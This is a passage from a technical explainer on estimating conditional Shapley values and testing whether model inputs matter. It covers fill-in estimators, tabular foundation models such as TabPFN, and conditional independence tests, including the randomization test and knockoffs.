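Marginal fill-in needs only a table of past cases, because the replacement values can come from any row. Conditional fill-in avoids most of the impossible inputs that marginal fill-in creates, but it needs the distribution of the removed inputs given the remaining ones. Analysts rarely know that distribution and have to estimate it, usually from the same table. The definitions of strong and weak relevance depend on it too.

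### Thirty distributions or a billion

To decide whether an input is strongly relevant, we need only its distribution given all the others, so a model with 30 inputs requires 30 distributions. Ruling out weak relevance is much harder because we have to check every subset of the other inputs. Conditional Shapley values also average over all subsets. Thirty inputs have 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) subsets, and each one except the empty set and the full set has its own conditional distribution.

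Sampling makes Shapley values practical to compute. Aas and colleagues build on Kernel SHAP, which draws subsets of inputs at random in proportion to their weight. Most subsets have so little weight that leaving them out hardly changes the scores. But drawing more subsets doesn't correct errors from filling in the removed inputs badly. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, treat sampling subsets and filling in removed inputs as separate problems when they compare 24 algorithms.

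Correlation also makes the sampling harder. Chen and colleagues estimated the scores of a linear model 20 times from a fixed number of sampled subsets, using three inputs whose distribution they knew exactly. All 20 estimates agreed when the inputs were independent, and they differed more as the correlation increased.

Testing only a sample of the subsets can miss weak relevance, because an input may add information to only a few of them. In Correlated XOR, X2 adds information to just 4 of the 16 subsets of the other inputs, those that contain X1 but not X4. If the target were the XOR of ten independent fair coin tosses, each input would add information to only one of the 512 subsets of the other nine.

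### What access to the model makes easier

A trained model can be run on any input, and it always returns the same output for the same input. Only the distribution of the inputs is unknown, and estimating it doesn't require recorded outcomes. A bank, for example, can use application forms from people it refused, even though it never learned whether they would have defaulted.

Often an analyst needs only the conditional average v(S), not the whole distribution. This average is a single number, the best prediction of the output from the inputs in S. To estimate it, the analyst can run the model on every row, delete the columns outside S, and fit a regression that predicts the output from the remaining columns. When S contains every input except Xi, the regression's error gives the graded version of strong relevance for Xi. Doing this for each of 30 inputs takes 30 regressions.

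The alternative is to draw values for the removed inputs, run the model on the completed cases and average the outputs. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches. With 250 draws for each subset, the sampling methods had to run an eight-input model 15,875,000 times to explain 250 of its predictions. The regression methods ran it only on the 1,000 training rows. But the same draws can be reused for any model with these inputs, while a regression has to be refitted for each new model. Sampling also lets the analyst look at the completed cases.

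### Assuming a shape for the data

The simplest way to draw removed values is to treat all inputs as jointly normal. The analyst calculates their means μ and covariance matrix Σ from the training data. If S is the set of kept inputs and R the set of removed ones, the removed inputs are then normal with

mean μR + ΣRS ΣSS⁻¹ (xS − μS) 
covariance ΣRR − ΣRS ΣSS⁻¹ ΣSR.

The first formula shifts the removed inputs according to how far the kept ones are from their own means. The second reduces their spread, because the kept inputs account for part of it.

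In their experiment, Chen and colleagues explained the model f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 at (1, 1, 1). All inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and in one version only X2 and X3 correlate, with coefficient ρ. If we condition only on x2 = 1, the mean of X3 becomes ρ, so the expected output v is 2 + 3ρ. If we condition only on x3 = 1, v = 3 + 2ρ. The conditional Shapley values are therefore 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. When ρ is 0.9, X2 gets 2.45. An analyst who estimated ρ as 0.8 would report 2.40, which is close enough for most purposes. The graded measure of strong relevance is much more sensitive to the same mistake. It gives X2 a score of 4(1 − ρ²), so the analyst would report 1.44 instead of 0.76.

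The normal model fails when the inputs depend on each other in ways that a covariance can't express. If X1 is standard normal and X2 = X1², their covariance is zero, so the model fills in X2 as if it were independent of X1. When X1 = 3, the model draws values of X2 scattered around 1, although X2 must be 9.

Aas and colleagues also tried a Gaussian copula, which lets each input have its own distribution. It converts each input's values to ranks and the ranks to normal scores, applies the formulas above, and converts the results back. Incomes therefore keep their long upper tail. But the copula still assumes that the scores are jointly normal, so it fails on X2 = X1² for the same reason. Both methods require the analyst to recode categories such as occupation as numbers first.

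### Borrowing values from similar cases

A third estimator from Aas and colleagues assumes no particular shape. It fills in the inputs outside S for a case x as follows.

1. Measure the distance D from x to every training row, using only the inputs in S and allowing for their variances and correlations.
2. Give each row the weight exp(−D²/2σ²), so that close rows count most.
3. Combine x's values for the inputs in S with the row's values for the other inputs, and run the model on the result.
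4. Take the weighted average of the outputs.

A small σ makes the estimate noisy because it depends on only a few rows. As σ grows, rows that don't resemble x also count, and the estimate approaches marginal fill-in.

With many kept inputs, no choice of σ works well, because no row resembles x in all of them. Suppose the inputs are independent and a tenth of the rows are close to x on any one of them. Out of 2,000 rows, the expected number close to x is 200 on one input, two on three inputs, and 0.002 on six. Correlation between the kept inputs slows this decline but doesn't stop it.

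Conditional inference trees are another way to find similar rows. For each subset, the algorithm splits the training rows by their kept inputs, but only where a significance test finds that the removed inputs depend on them. To fill in a case, the analyst draws the removed values from the group of rows that the case falls into. This works with categories as well as numbers, but it ignores any dependence that remains within a group. If one group covers ages 20 to 50, a 20-year-old can receive 25 years of work experience, which is the kind of impossible input that conditional fill-in should prevent.

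### One network for every subset

The trees and the separate regressions both require a new fit for each subset, but one variational autoencoder can cover all subsets. It has two neural networks, one that compresses a case into a short random code and one that turns codes back into cases. In VAEAC, a version by Ivanov and colleagues, a random selection of inputs is hidden in each training case, and the networks are trained to give the hidden values a high probability. The analyst later hides the inputs outside S and draws as many replacements as needed. A drawback is that no single subset gets much of the training.

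Regression can use the same idea. A single network receives cases with randomly chosen inputs masked and learns to predict the model's output on the complete case. Frye and colleagues replaced masked inputs with a value that never occurs in the data. Olsen and colleagues set masked inputs to zero and added an indicator of whether each input was masked, to distinguish masked values from real zeros. They also paired each mask with its opposite, which hides exactly the inputs that the first one shows.

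Other kinds of regression need the masked rows written out in advance. With eight inputs, 1,000 training rows become 254,000, and with 16 inputs they become 65,534,000.

### Simulations with known answers

When researchers generate the data themselves, they can calculate the true conditional Shapley values and measure each estimate's error. Aas and colleagues did this for a boosted-tree model with ten skewed, heavy-tailed inputs, using 2,000 training rows at a time.

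| Estimator | Mean absolute error of the scores |
|---|---|
| Marginal fill-in | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal model | 0.377 |
| Similar rows | 0.307 |
| Similar rows for up to three kept inputs, normal model for more | 0.199 |

The combined method is the most accurate because it uses similar rows only where enough of them exist. Aas and colleagues chose the limit of three informally, so other data might need a different one. The copula did worse than the normal model even though the inputs were far from normal, so a more flexible assumption isn't always safer. The error measured for marginal fill-in is an error only if the analyst wants conditional scores.

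Aas and colleagues also tried the combined method on a real model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts. For inputs that were almost independent of the rest, its scores largely agreed with those from marginal fill-in. For one customer, however, the group of inputs that raised the predicted risk most under the combined method lowered it most under marginal fill-in. The example shows how much the scores can depend on the fill-in method, but not how accurate either set is, because nobody knows the true scores for this model.

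Olsen and colleagues compared far more methods. They used eight normally distributed inputs, 1,000 training rows, and correlations between neighbouring inputs from 0 to 0.9. The normal and copula models were the most accurate in nearly all the tests with correlated inputs, but the data were normal, which gave these models an unfair advantage. Without correlation, conditional trees were often the most accurate, with marginal fill-in close behind.

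How well each regression method did depended on whether it could match the form of the model. Linear regression was the best method of all for a linear model with correlated inputs, but did badly when the model multiplied inputs together. Additive regression, which sums a separate curve for each input, handled curved effects but also fell behind when the model contained products. With only 100 training rows, marginal fill-in became more accurate relative to the other methods, because they had too little data to learn how the inputs depend on each other.

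### Measuring error when the truth is unknown

On real data, researchers usually rely on a measure that Frye and colleagues proposed. It is the squared difference between the model's output and the estimate of v(S), averaged over test cases and subsets. For each subset, its expected value has two parts:

E[(f(X) − v̂(S))²] = E[Var(f(X) | XS)] + E[(v(S) − v̂(S))²].

The second part is the error we care about. The first part is the variation that remains once the inputs in S are known, and it is the same for every estimator. A lower total therefore indicates a better estimate, but the total doesn't show how close the best estimator is to the truth. For example, if f = x1 and the two inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, a perfect estimator scores 0 when we keep X1 and 0.19 when we keep X2, for an average of 0.095.

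The measure also weights all subsets equally, whereas the Shapley value weights all subset sizes equally. With 14 inputs, subsets of seven make up 21% of the average, and subsets of one make up less than 0.1%. An estimator could therefore predict the output poorly from single inputs without noticeably raising its average, even though the Shapley value gives those predictions as much total weight as the ones from seven inputs.

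### Tabular foundation models

The newest estimators are neural networks pretrained to make predictions from tables. The best known, TabPFN, was trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), these datasets come from two kinds of random process: simulated systems of causes and effects, and neural networks with random weights. TabPFN takes labelled rows together with new rows and predicts the new labels in a single pass, without changing its weights.

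This removes the main obstacle to fitting a separate regression for each subset. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) labelled each row with the output of the model they wanted to explain, gave TabPFN only the columns in S, and used its predictions as estimates of v(S). They first repeated the hardest simulation from Olsen and colleagues' study. TabPFN beat every other regression, and at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 it also beat the trees and VAEAC. The normal model was still the most accurate, but its accuracy dropped noticeably when they replaced the normal data with skewed data.

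They then used real datasets. The last two columns of this table show the measure from Frye and colleagues, on a different scale for each dataset.

| Dataset | Inputs | Average correlation | Marginal fill-in | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 7 | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.135 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Adult (census records) | 14 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.029 |

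TabPFN was the best method on the abalone and diabetes data. Regressions based on decision trees did better on the other two datasets, probably because the models being explained were also made of trees, whose outputs change in sudden steps. Olsen and Christensen call TabPFN slightly worse in these cases, but that seems to understate the gap on the wine data, where it barely improved on ignoring the dependence. A version also trained on real data did somewhat better there, at about 0.13.

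TabPFN was much less accurate when a single copy was used for every subset, with the removed columns treated as missing. In that setup, it scored between 5 and 7 on the abalone data in most versions. Olsen and Christensen suspect that its synthetic training data contained few tables with whole columns missing.

Even with TabPFN, the number of subsets limits how many inputs the method can handle. Running one pass for every subset took 33 seconds in total for the seven abalone inputs and more than 11 hours for the 14 census inputs. The census table also had about ten times as many rows, but most of the increase came from the 128 times as many subsets.

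### Filling in images

A photograph has far too many pixels for this approach, so analysts remove whole regions and fill the gaps with a generative model. Burns and colleagues object to older methods that blur a region or cover it with noise, because classifiers aren't trained on such images and their outputs on them may mean little. One of their examples is a photograph of two impala. Painting over the animal on the right greatly reduced the classifier's probability for "impala", but painting over the one on the left, the only one LIME had selected, hardly changed it.

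Many current image generators are diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from images and produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. To fill a gap, the program starts with noise in the missing region and restores the known pixels at every step, so that the new region comes to fit its surroundings. This only approximates a draw from the true conditional distribution. Other diffusion models are trained on images with gaps to fill them directly. With either method, each fill-in can take many runs of a large network, and v(S) is an average over many fill-ins. Burns and colleagues, using earlier generative models, already found thousands of draws per region impractical and designed a test that needs only one.

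A generator can also produce convincing images from the wrong distribution. Suppose that 30% of photographs with a given background have a bird in the missing region, and the classifier returns 1 for a bird and 0 otherwise. A generator that always paints empty sky gives v(S) = 0 instead of 0.3, but every image looks flawless, so inspecting the images would not reveal the error. Even an accurate generator hides a classifier's reliance on a car's wheels if it reconstructs the wheels from the rest of the car, but this is a limit of strong relevance, not an estimation error.

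### Filling in text

Masked language models learn to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. For a single missing word, such a model directly returns the distribution that strong relevance requires. Two missing words are harder because separate predictions can each be plausible but not fit together. In "The capital of ___ is ___", the model may predict France for the first gap and Rome for the second. Filling the gaps one after the other prevents this, but the result can depend on the order, because the model's predictions for different gaps need not come from a single joint distribution.

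Generative language models predict each word from the words before it. This gives a consistent joint distribution, but the prediction for a missing word ignores the words after it. To account for those later words, the analyst has to weight every candidate by how probable it makes those words. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000 candidates for one missing word and 125 trillion for three. In practice, developers train models on text with the missing passage moved to the end, or analysts sample a limited number of candidates.

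Both kinds of language model estimate the distribution of the text they were trained on. If a classifier reads hospital notes and the language model was trained mostly on websites, its replacements can be fluent English but improbable in a hospital note.

### How estimation errors turn into false or missed credit

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example with a known answer. Z and W are independent standard normal inputs, and we set the correlation between Z and a third input, Q, to 0.9. We leave out the noise in the paper's version, so the model is f = z·w, which does not use Q.

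Q scores 0 on the graded measure of strong relevance, because a regression on Z and W predicts the output exactly. Without Z, the best prediction is 0.9·q·w, which leaves an error of 0.19. Without W, Q and Z don't help predict the output, and the error is 1. The table compares these scores and the Shapley shares of the output's variance with those an analyst would get from three flawed regressions.

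| Regression | Strong relevance: Z, W, Q | Shapley share: Z, W, Q |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.19, 1, 0 | 0.230, 0.635, 0.135 |
| Returns 70% of the right value | 0.26, 1, 0.09 | 0.239, 0.608, 0.153 |
| Additive, so misses the product | 1, 1, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Memorizes the rows it is scored on | 0, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

Q's strong-relevance score is the error of the regression on Z and W, so any misfit in that regression inflates the score even though the model ignores Q. The additive regression is the extreme case because it can't represent z·w, which makes Q look as important as W.

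A regression that memorizes its training rows makes the opposite error. It reproduces the output from whichever inputs remain, so no input seems to add anything, and the two that the model uses get no credit. Testing on new rows prevents this mistake. Sampling methods can also give an input too little credit. If a normal model overestimates the correlation between Z and Q as 0.95, its replacements for Z vary too little, and Z's score falls from 0.19 to about 0.10.

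Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also ran simulations with up to 50 inputs, some of them proxies like Q and others near-copies that affect the outcome only through their average. They ranked the inputs by LOCO (the rise in error without an input), selected as many from the top as truly had a non-zero score, and counted how many were correct. Each wrong choice therefore also meant that a relevant input was missed. The foundation models mostly did about as well as boosted trees. One exception was the setting with 50 inputs, 1,000 rows, a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome made only of products. There, 67% of the inputs chosen with the newest TabPFN were correct, and 57% with TabICLv2, another tabular foundation model, while boosted trees averaged 75%.

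The foundation models nevertheless predicted this kind of outcome better, on average across the study's sample sizes and correlations. Good predictions don't guarantee finding the right inputs when each input's own contribution is tiny. At a correlation of 0.9, one member of a pair of near-copies adds only 5% of the variance that its product contributes. The simulated outcomes also contained noise, which makes the task harder than explaining a trained model whose outputs are exact.

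### Where the estimates are good enough

When there are few inputs and many rows of data, the analyst can read conditional probabilities for common combinations of inputs directly from the counts. Ten yes/no inputs have 1,024 combinations, so a table of a million rows has almost a thousand rows for each on average. With 30 yes/no inputs, the same table has about one row for every thousand combinations, so the estimates depend mainly on what the estimator assumes.

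For numerical data, the evidence is best for conditional Shapley values with up to about a dozen inputs and at least a thousand rows. In Olsen and colleagues' simulations, the separate regressions estimated v(S) more accurately as correlation rose, presumably because the kept inputs then predict the removed ones better. Analysts can check their results by comparing estimators that make different assumptions, such as a normal model and a tree-based regression. If both give an input a similar score, the score probably doesn't depend much on either set of assumptions.

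Strong relevance is harder to estimate for inputs that are near-copies of each other, as Raskutti and colleagues showed in a simulation. More data helps to measure a small score, but for continuous inputs, no statistical test can reliably show that a score is exactly zero without assumptions about the distribution. Weak relevance can't feasibly be estimated for 30 inputs unless the analyst can rule out most subsets in advance.

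Every estimator has difficulty with unusual cases, which are often the ones people most want explained. If an applicant has an income and an occupation that never occur together in the training data, there are no similar rows to estimate from. A normal model or a neural network will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating. Marginal fill-in makes the model extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its training data, and for this applicant, conditional fill-in makes the estimator do the same.

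## Can a statistical test show that an input matters?

Even an input that contributes nothing rarely gets an estimated score of exactly zero, because the estimate comes from a limited number of rows. A statistical test is a procedure for deciding whether a score is larger than chance would produce. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that the input does not matter. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the null hypothesis is true. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is no higher than a limit set in advance, usually 5%. A test is valid if it rejects a true null hypothesis no more often than that limit. Its power is the probability that it rejects a false one.

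### Two null hypotheses

"The input does not matter" can be a claim about the data or about the model. The claim about the data involves no trained model. It is that Xi is not strongly relevant, which means the target is independent of Xi once we know all the other inputs.

The claim about the model is that its output would look the same if a plausible draw replaced the input. Burns and colleagues' null hypothesis for a single case x is that f(x) has the same distribution as the model's outputs when xi is replaced by draws that depend only on the other inputs. This hypothesis does not involve the target.

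The claim about the data can be true when the claim about the model is false. Suppose the target equals X1, X2 is a noisy copy of X1, and a network returns f = ½x1 + ½x2. The claim about the data is true of X2 because X1 already determines the target, but the claim about the model is false whenever x2 is unusual given x1, because replacing x2 with a value typical for that x1 would noticeably change the output.

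### Why no test is valid for all continuous data

Independence without conditioning is easy to test. If X and Y are independent, shuffling the X column doesn't change the distribution of the table, so the analyst can compare the real table with shuffled ones. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2019) proved that no comparable test exists for conditional independence when the conditioning variables are continuous.

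Let X be the tested input and Z the other inputs. If a test rejects at most 5% of the time under every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then by the theorem it also rejects at most 5% of the time under every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given Z. It therefore has no more power than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. The same holds for any other limit in place of 5% and for any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

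The proof hides the value of X in the fine digits of Z. Shah and Peters use binary digits, but the idea is the same in decimals. Suppose X and Y are dependent given Z, and one row has x = 0.835206 and z = 0.417126 after we cut both off at six decimals. We append the digits of x to those of z, which gives z = 0.417126835206. No number in the table has moved by more than a millionth, so a test that rejects on the original table will almost always reject on the altered one. But the new Z determines X exactly, so X adds nothing once we know Z, and the null hypothesis is true of the altered data. A valid test can reject there at most 5% of the time, so it can't reject much more often on the original data. Cutting the numbers off at a later digit removes the remaining difference. The full proof also adds a little noise to keep the distribution continuous, and it covers tests whose result could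 change after a tiny shift in the data.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) give a shorter proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. It uses a population of a billion rows drawn from a distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z. Because Z is continuous, no two rows share a value of Z, so within this population Z determines both X and Y, and the null hypothesis is true. A valid test on 1,000 random draws from the population therefore rejects at most 5% of the time. But these draws almost never include the same row twice, so they are distributed almost exactly like 1,000 fresh rows from the original distribution. With n draws from a population of M rows, the test's rejection rates on the draws and on fresh rows differ by at most n(n − 1)/(2M), which is 0.05 percentage points here. A larger population makes the difference as small as we like.

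The distributions in these proofs are ones we wouldn't expect in practice, where, for example, the seventh decimal of a blood pressure reading encodes the patient's age. Conditional independence tests can still be useful despite the theorem, but only under the assumption that such cases don't occur. Shah and Peters conclude that analysts need to know their subject to choose a suitable test.

### Guarantees that hold only in the long run

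The theorem is about tests that limit false positives for all distributions at once. Many ordinary tests have a weaker property: for each distribution in which the null hypothesis is true, the false positive rate eventually settles at 5% or below as the sample grows, but some distributions may need far more rows than others. The t-test for a mean of zero has only this weaker property unless we assume more than a finite variance. Two earlier papers claimed to have a conditional independence test that had this property and also found every dependence in the long run, but both proofs contained errors.

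*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that no such test exists, even if the variables have smooth densities. Any test with the weaker guarantee has power that stays barely above 5% against some dependent distributions, however many rows the analyst collects.

The "not quite" in the title refers to a positive result. Let Δ measure the strength of the dependence, with zero meaning conditional independence, and let δ be a threshold that the analyst chooses. Sutherland constructs a test that in the long run rejects with probability

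α + (1 − α) · min(1, Δ/δ),

where α is the limit on false positives. At α = 5%, the test always finds a dependence as strong as the threshold. It finds one half as strong 52.5% of the time, and one a tenth as strong 14.5% of the time. Lowering the threshold towards zero as the sample grows would eventually reveal every dependence. However, for some distribution without any conditional dependence, the false positive rate would then come arbitrarily close to 100% at some large sample sizes. These results are of limited practical help because nobody knows how many rows "the long run" requires.

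### Discrete inputs, smoothness and residuals

If the other inputs are discrete, the analyst can group the rows that agree on all of them and shuffle X within each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this local permutation test is valid without further assumptions. Its power depends on how many rows match. With 30 yes/no inputs and all combinations equally likely, a million rows contain only about 930 pairs that agree on the 29 inputs other than X. Rows without a match contribute nothing, so the test never rejects if no two rows match.

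For continuous inputs, the analyst can assume that the distributions of X and Y change only slightly when Z changes slightly. This rules out information hidden in the fine digits of Z, so the analyst can reasonably compare rows whose values of Z are close but not equal. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) gives the amount of data this requires when Z is a single number between 0 and 1. If X and Y are categories, the smallest departure from conditional independence that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of rows. Detecting a departure half as large therefore takes about 5.7 times as many rows. If X and Y are also continuous and their conditional density has bounded slopes, it takes about 11 times as many.

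*Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, by Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), combines shuffling with the smoothness assumption. Without looking at X or Y, the analyst sorts the rows into small bins with similar values of Z. In the simplest version, each bin is a pair of neighbours. If the analyst suspects that X and Y rise together, they can predict that the row with the larger X in each pair also has the larger Y. If X and Y are independent given Z, each prediction is close to a coin toss. The probability of at least nine correct predictions out of ten is then about 11/1,024, so nine correct predictions give a p-value of about 0.011.

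An earlier version by Kim and colleagues used about n^(2/5) bins fixed in advance, which for 10,000 rows means 40 bins with an average of 250 rows each. Smaller bins reduce false positives because their rows are more alike. The new paper proves that even a test using bins of just two rows loses at most a constant amount of power relative to the best possible test, as long as the smoothness assumption holds. The paper's limit on false positives depends on how similar the rows in a bin are, and with many inputs, even the nearest row can be far away.

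Shah and Peters propose a test that uses regression instead of matching. The analyst predicts X from Z and Y from Z, multiplies the two prediction errors in each row, and tests whether the products average to zero. In large samples, this keeps false positives near the limit if, roughly, the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. But the test misses any dependence that cancels out in the average. For example, let X and Z be independent fair coin tosses and Y = X XOR Z. The best prediction of either X or Y from Z is ½. The product of the errors is ¼ whenever Z = 0 and −¼ whenever Z = 1, which averages to zero even though X is strongly relevant.

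### The conditional randomization test

Testing also becomes possible if we know the distribution of X given Z. The conditional randomization test, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this distribution and needs no assumption about how the target depends on the inputs.

1. Choose a number T that should be large if X matters, such as the accuracy of a model that predicts Y from X and Z.
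2. Calculate T on the real data.
3. In every row, replace x with a new draw from its distribution given z, without looking at y, and calculate T again.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are K resampled values of T.
5. Count the resampled values that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by K + 1.

If 3 of 99 resamples give a T at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04.

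If Y is independent of X given Z, the real column is another draw from the distribution that produced the other 99. Each of the 100 columns is then equally likely to have the largest T, so the real one ranks among the top four at most 4% of the time. The added 1 counts the real column.

An analyst who tests 1,000 useless inputs at the 5% level can expect about 50 false positives. Large studies therefore usually control the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the inputs they report. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values of all N inputs and finding the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/N, where q is the target rate. It then selects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Using only 99 resamples is a problem when there are many inputs, because no p-value can be lower than 0.01. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%,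 the procedure then selects either at least 100 inputs or none.

The test is valid only if the distribution of X given Z is correct, and in practice that distribution is usually estimated. *Black Box FDR* (Tansey, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used the test to find which gene mutations help a neural network predict whether cancer cells respond to a drug. Its simulations had 100 to 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, at least 25 of which had no connection with the outcome. The false discovery rate exceeded the 10% target in small samples, where the estimated conditional distributions fitted poorly, but stayed within the target in moderate and large samples.

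### Testing a fixed network on held-out data

If T is the accuracy of a newly trained model, every resample requires training another model. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *The Holdout Randomization Test*. The analyst trains the model once and measures its error on rows kept out of training, then resamples only X in those rows and runs the same model on them again.

Because the network never changes during the test, the p-value can also show that the network uses X. If the network does not use X, new values of x leave every output as it was. All 99 resampled errors then equal the real one, and since ties count as at least as extreme, p = (1 + 99)/100 = 1. A p-value below 1 therefore proves that some output changed when only x changed, which means that the network uses X. This holds even if the estimated distribution of X given Z is badly wrong, but it requires that the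 network always return the same output for the same input.

A single changed output is enough to prove that the network uses X, even if the p-value is large. A p-value of 0.01 also suggests that the real values of X help this network predict the target better than plausible substitutes do. Unlike the first conclusion, this one depends on the conditional distribution.

An input with a large p-value may be unused or redundant. If f = x1 and X2 is an exact copy of X1, every draw of X1 given X2 equals the original value, so p = 1, as it would for an unused input. In the example with f = ½x1 + ½x2, replacing X2 changes the outputs, but the real values of X2 predict the target no better than the replacements, so the p-value is as likely to be high as low. Looking at the outputs instead of the errors would show that this network uses X2.

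When two inputs are nearly copies of each other, the test can still detect that the model uses one of them, but it may need many rows. Suppose the model is f = x1, the target is X1 plus standard normal noise, and X1 and X2 are standard normal with correlation r. The table gives the test's approximate power to detect that the model uses X1, based on squared errors on 100 held-out rows, a 5% significance level and many resamples.

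| Correlation r | Power to detect X1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 40% |
| 0.999 | 12% |
| 1 | 0% |

With 1,000 held-out rows, the power at r = 0.99 rises to over 99%. For exact copies, more rows don't help.

Shuffling X instead of drawing it given Z would preserve the power, but it tests a different hypothesis. Suppose X1 and X2 in the network f = ½x1 + ½x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the target is again X1. The network's mean squared error is 0.05. Conditional draws of X2 leave it at 0.05 on average, while shuffling X2 raises it to 0.5. The resulting tiny p-value is correct evidence that the network uses X2, but a false positive if the analyst is testing whether X2 adds information about the target. In *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, Dai, Shen and Pan (2022) report a simulation in which permutation tests had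 greatly inflated false positive rates for this reason.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs, another method from Candès and colleagues, test all inputs together using one artificial column for each. The analyst creates these columns, the knockoffs, without looking at the target. Swapping any input with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The analyst then scores inputs and knockoffs in the same way, for example by their weights in a model trained on both, and calculates

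zi = score of input i − score of its knockoff.

If an input adds nothing about the target, zi is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative differences therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. For a target false discovery rate q, the analyst finds the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of zi ≤ −t) / (number of zi ≥ t) ≤ q,

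and reports the inputs with zi ≥ t. Suppose 25 inputs have differences of at least 2 and three have differences of −2 or less. The ratio is 4/25 = 0.16, which is low enough for a target of 20%. If a threshold of 1 gives 30 positive and seven negative differences, the ratio is 8/30 = 0.27, which is too high. Because the numerator is at least 1, a target of 20% means reporting at least five inputs or none, so the method can't test one input on its own.

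Knockoffs can't detect exact copies either. If X1 always equals X2, the swapping condition forces the knockoff of X1 to equal X2 too. The knockoff is then identical to X1, so no score can distinguish the two.

### Testing a single prediction

Burns and colleagues adapt these methods to test the claim about the model. Their Interpretability Randomization Test draws replacements for an input, runs the model on each, and counts how many outputs are at least as extreme as f(x). It calculates the p-value with the same formula as the conditional randomization test. Their faster One-Shot Feature Test draws one replacement per input and applies the knockoff threshold to the changes in output.

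Both tests identify an input as important only if its value has a surprising effect. Suppose the model is f = x1, which always uses X1, and X1 is standard normal. At x1 = 4, hardly any replacement produces an output as high, so the test identifies X1 as important. At x1 = 0.1, nearly half of the replacements produce a higher output, so the test doesn't identify X1 as important even though the model uses it.

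This affects what the error rates in their simulations mean. One model was a neural network trained to return the sum of the absolute values of 25 inputs. About 30% of the values came from a normal distribution around 4, and the rest came from the distribution that also supplied the replacements. Only the unusual values counted as important, so a "false discovery" is an input with an ordinary value, even though the network uses it. The other model had 100 inputs in 50 pairs, and a pair affected the output only if both inputs had an absolute value of at least 3. The target false discovery rate was 20%.

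| Model | Inputs | Randomization test: false discoveries | Randomization test: power | One-shot test: false discoveries | One-shot test: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Independent | 13.9% | 97.9% | 21.2% | 96.2% |
| Network | Correlated | 12.9% | 71.6% | 14.2% | 61.1% |
| Pairs | Independent | 0.2% | 39.3% | 0.6% | 83.6% |
| Pairs | Correlated | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 2.5% |

Correlation reduced power much more than it affected the error rates, and left almost no power for the pairs model. Burns and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the replacements in these simulations, so results on real data could be worse.

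For photographs, a generative model produces the replacements, which can be unrealistic. In a picture of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the classifier's probability for "airship" from 0.970 to 0.052. Replacing a patch of sky lowered it to 0.811, and the one-shot test selected that patch too, because the generated sky looked wrong. The classifier uses those pixels, since its output changed, but the result doesn't show that it would respond to a different, realistic sky. The selections also depended on the exact patches. When Burns and colleagues shifted the patches by one pixel in each direction, the overlap between two sets of selections averaged 75%.

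The one-shot test's guarantee is weak for images as well. For several independent images with up to N patches each, the proven limit on the false discovery rate is N times the target. With five patches and a target of 20%, the limit is 100%, which the rate could never exceed anyway.

### Refitting the model without an input

Some tests, such as LOCO, avoid conditional distributions by training a second model without the input. Dai and colleagues test a hypothesis about the best possible predictors instead of two particular models. Their null hypothesis is that the best predictor with the tested inputs is no more accurate than the best predictor without them.

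To test this, the analyst sets aside some rows and makes a copy of the data, replacing the tested inputs with a constant. One network trains on the original data and another on the copy. The test statistic is the average difference between their losses on the held-out rows, divided by its standard error. If the null hypothesis is true, both networks approach the same predictor as the data grow, so the difference and its standard error both shrink towards zero and their ratio becomes unreliable. Dai and colleagues prevent this by adding a little random noise to each row's difference. They also use most of the data for training. Under one of their schemes, 98,336 of 100,000 rows train the networks and 1,664 test them.

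This approach still has to assume that both networks approach the best predictors quickly enough. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the null hypothesis is equivalent to conditional independence, so Shah and Peters's theorem applies to it. The assumption excludes their hidden-digit distributions, because no ordinary network would learn to read X from the fine digits of Z. In Dai and colleagues' simulations with a 5% limit, false positive rates were close to 5% and power approached 100% as the sample grew.

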